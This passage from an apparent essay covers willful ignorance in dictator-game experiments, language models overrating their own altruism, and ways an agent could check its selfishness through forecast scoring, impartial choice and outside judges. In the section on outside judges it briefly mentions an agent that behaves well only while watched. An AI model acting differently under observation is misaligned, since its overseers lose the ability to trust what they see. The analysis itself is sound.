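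The agent learns more from its decision not to look. If λ is above 1/4, a dictator who looks can switch to the equal split when it is better, which happens half the time and gains 4λ − 1 each time. At λ = 0.5, looking is worth 0.5 × (4 × 0.5 − 1) = 0.5. Everyone with a weight above 1/4 should therefore look, and the share who take the $6 should be the same in both versions, but it more than doubled when looking was optional.

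But the dictators who didn't look may not have wanted an excuse. At λ = 0.3, looking is worth only 0.1, and a little laziness could outweigh that. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested this by having some people choose payments for two strangers. These people couldn't be selfish, so they had nothing to hide from themselves, yet many still didn't look. Across four studies with 4,626 people in total, Exley and Kessler attribute at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance in the usual version to people's concern for how they appear. Inattention, confusion and a dislike of choosing between people may explain some of the rest.

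The size of the effect also varies. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined results from 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided the information. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower than when people had the information, a smaller drop than in the three experiments above. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that the share who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies. That share can fall sharply when ignorance is no longer the default, and some studies have found no effect.

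### Language models that rate themselves

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, asked 24 language models to rate their own altruism on a 15-item questionnaire and then to choose between self-interested and altruistic options in 17 situations. On average, the models rated themselves at 77.5% of the maximum and chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. Eighteen of the 24 rated themselves more than five points above their rate of altruistic choices.

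Andric calls this gap overconfidence, but a score of 77.5% on a questionnaire is not a forecast that one will choose altruistically 77.5% of the time. The models also chose as if advising a friend, so their own interests were never at stake. Someone who advises a friend to give away $100 may be unwilling to give away $100 of their own.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), researchers trained language models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models predicted themselves better than other models trained on the same data did, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. This suggests that a program could have an advantage in predicting itself that Dunning's students mostly lacked, though it doesn't show that models can accurately report how selfish they are.

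### How the agent could check itself

An agent could test its picture of itself by forecasting its choices and scoring the forecasts. One common score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the agent cooperates and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose an agent cooperates 61% of the time, as the people in the prisoner's dilemma experiment did. If it always forecasts 84%, its average score is

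0.61 × (0.84 − 1)² + 0.39 × (0.84 − 0)² = 0.291

If the agent forecasts 64%, which is what people expected of others, it scores 0.239, very close to the best possible score of 0.238. This check shows when an agent has treated its good intentions as a prediction of what it will do.

But an agent could correctly predict that it will take the $6 without looking, get a perfect score, and still think it would have shared the money if it had known. To detect chosen ignorance, it should compare the choices it makes with full information to those it makes when it can avoid knowing. It should also test for other kinds of excuse, because Ahumada and colleagues found that people who avoided information were no more likely than others to use risk or convenient beliefs as an excuse.

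The agent could also choose without knowing which party it is. In one of Batson's studies, people were more likely to accept the experimenter's assignment of tasks when it gave them the better one. They couldn't have done this if they had decided before learning whom the assignment favoured. This check detects an agent that adjusts its idea of fairness to suit itself. Suppose our agent says it took A because A was fairer, but it would choose B if it had Harsanyi's equal chance of being either party. Then fairness probably wasn't its reason for taking A.

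But this check can't measure λ, because even a purely selfish agent would choose B. To measure λ, the agent could compare the trades it makes between itself and a stranger with those it makes between two strangers, as in Exley and Kessler's control condition. If it thinks one stranger should give up 6 units so that another gains 20, but won't give up 6 units itself for the same gain, it is giving its own welfare extra weight. The comparison won't reveal a bias that affects both judgements, such as a habit of underestimating how much people gain from help.

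An outside judge might notice such a habit, because the judge has less reason to share it. Dunning recommends asking someone else to predict our behaviour when the prediction matters. This only helps if the judge doesn't have the same bias. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* points out that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when all their peers hold it too. An exact copy of the agent would judge the agent's habits poorly, because it has them too. A judge may also miss doubts and motives that the agent can observe in itself. A selfish agent that wants to seem generous can also behave well while the judge is watching.

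### An accurate measurement and a missing target

Suppose the agent thought its λ was 0.6, and these checks convince it that λ is really 0.2. Alice and Bob both accept the new figure. Alice thinks the right weight is 0.5, so she used to consider the agent slightly too generous and now considers it too selfish. Bob thinks the right weight is 0.1, so he considers it too generous either way. The correction reversed Alice's verdict on the agent, but it gave neither of them a reason to change their view of the right weight.

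The agent's own response also depends on its target. If it really wants a weight of 0.6, it has discovered that it is failing to live up to its values, and it has a reason to change its behaviour. If 0.2 describes everything it wants, it was only wrong about itself, so it can correct its forecasts, stop calling itself generous, and go on taking option A.
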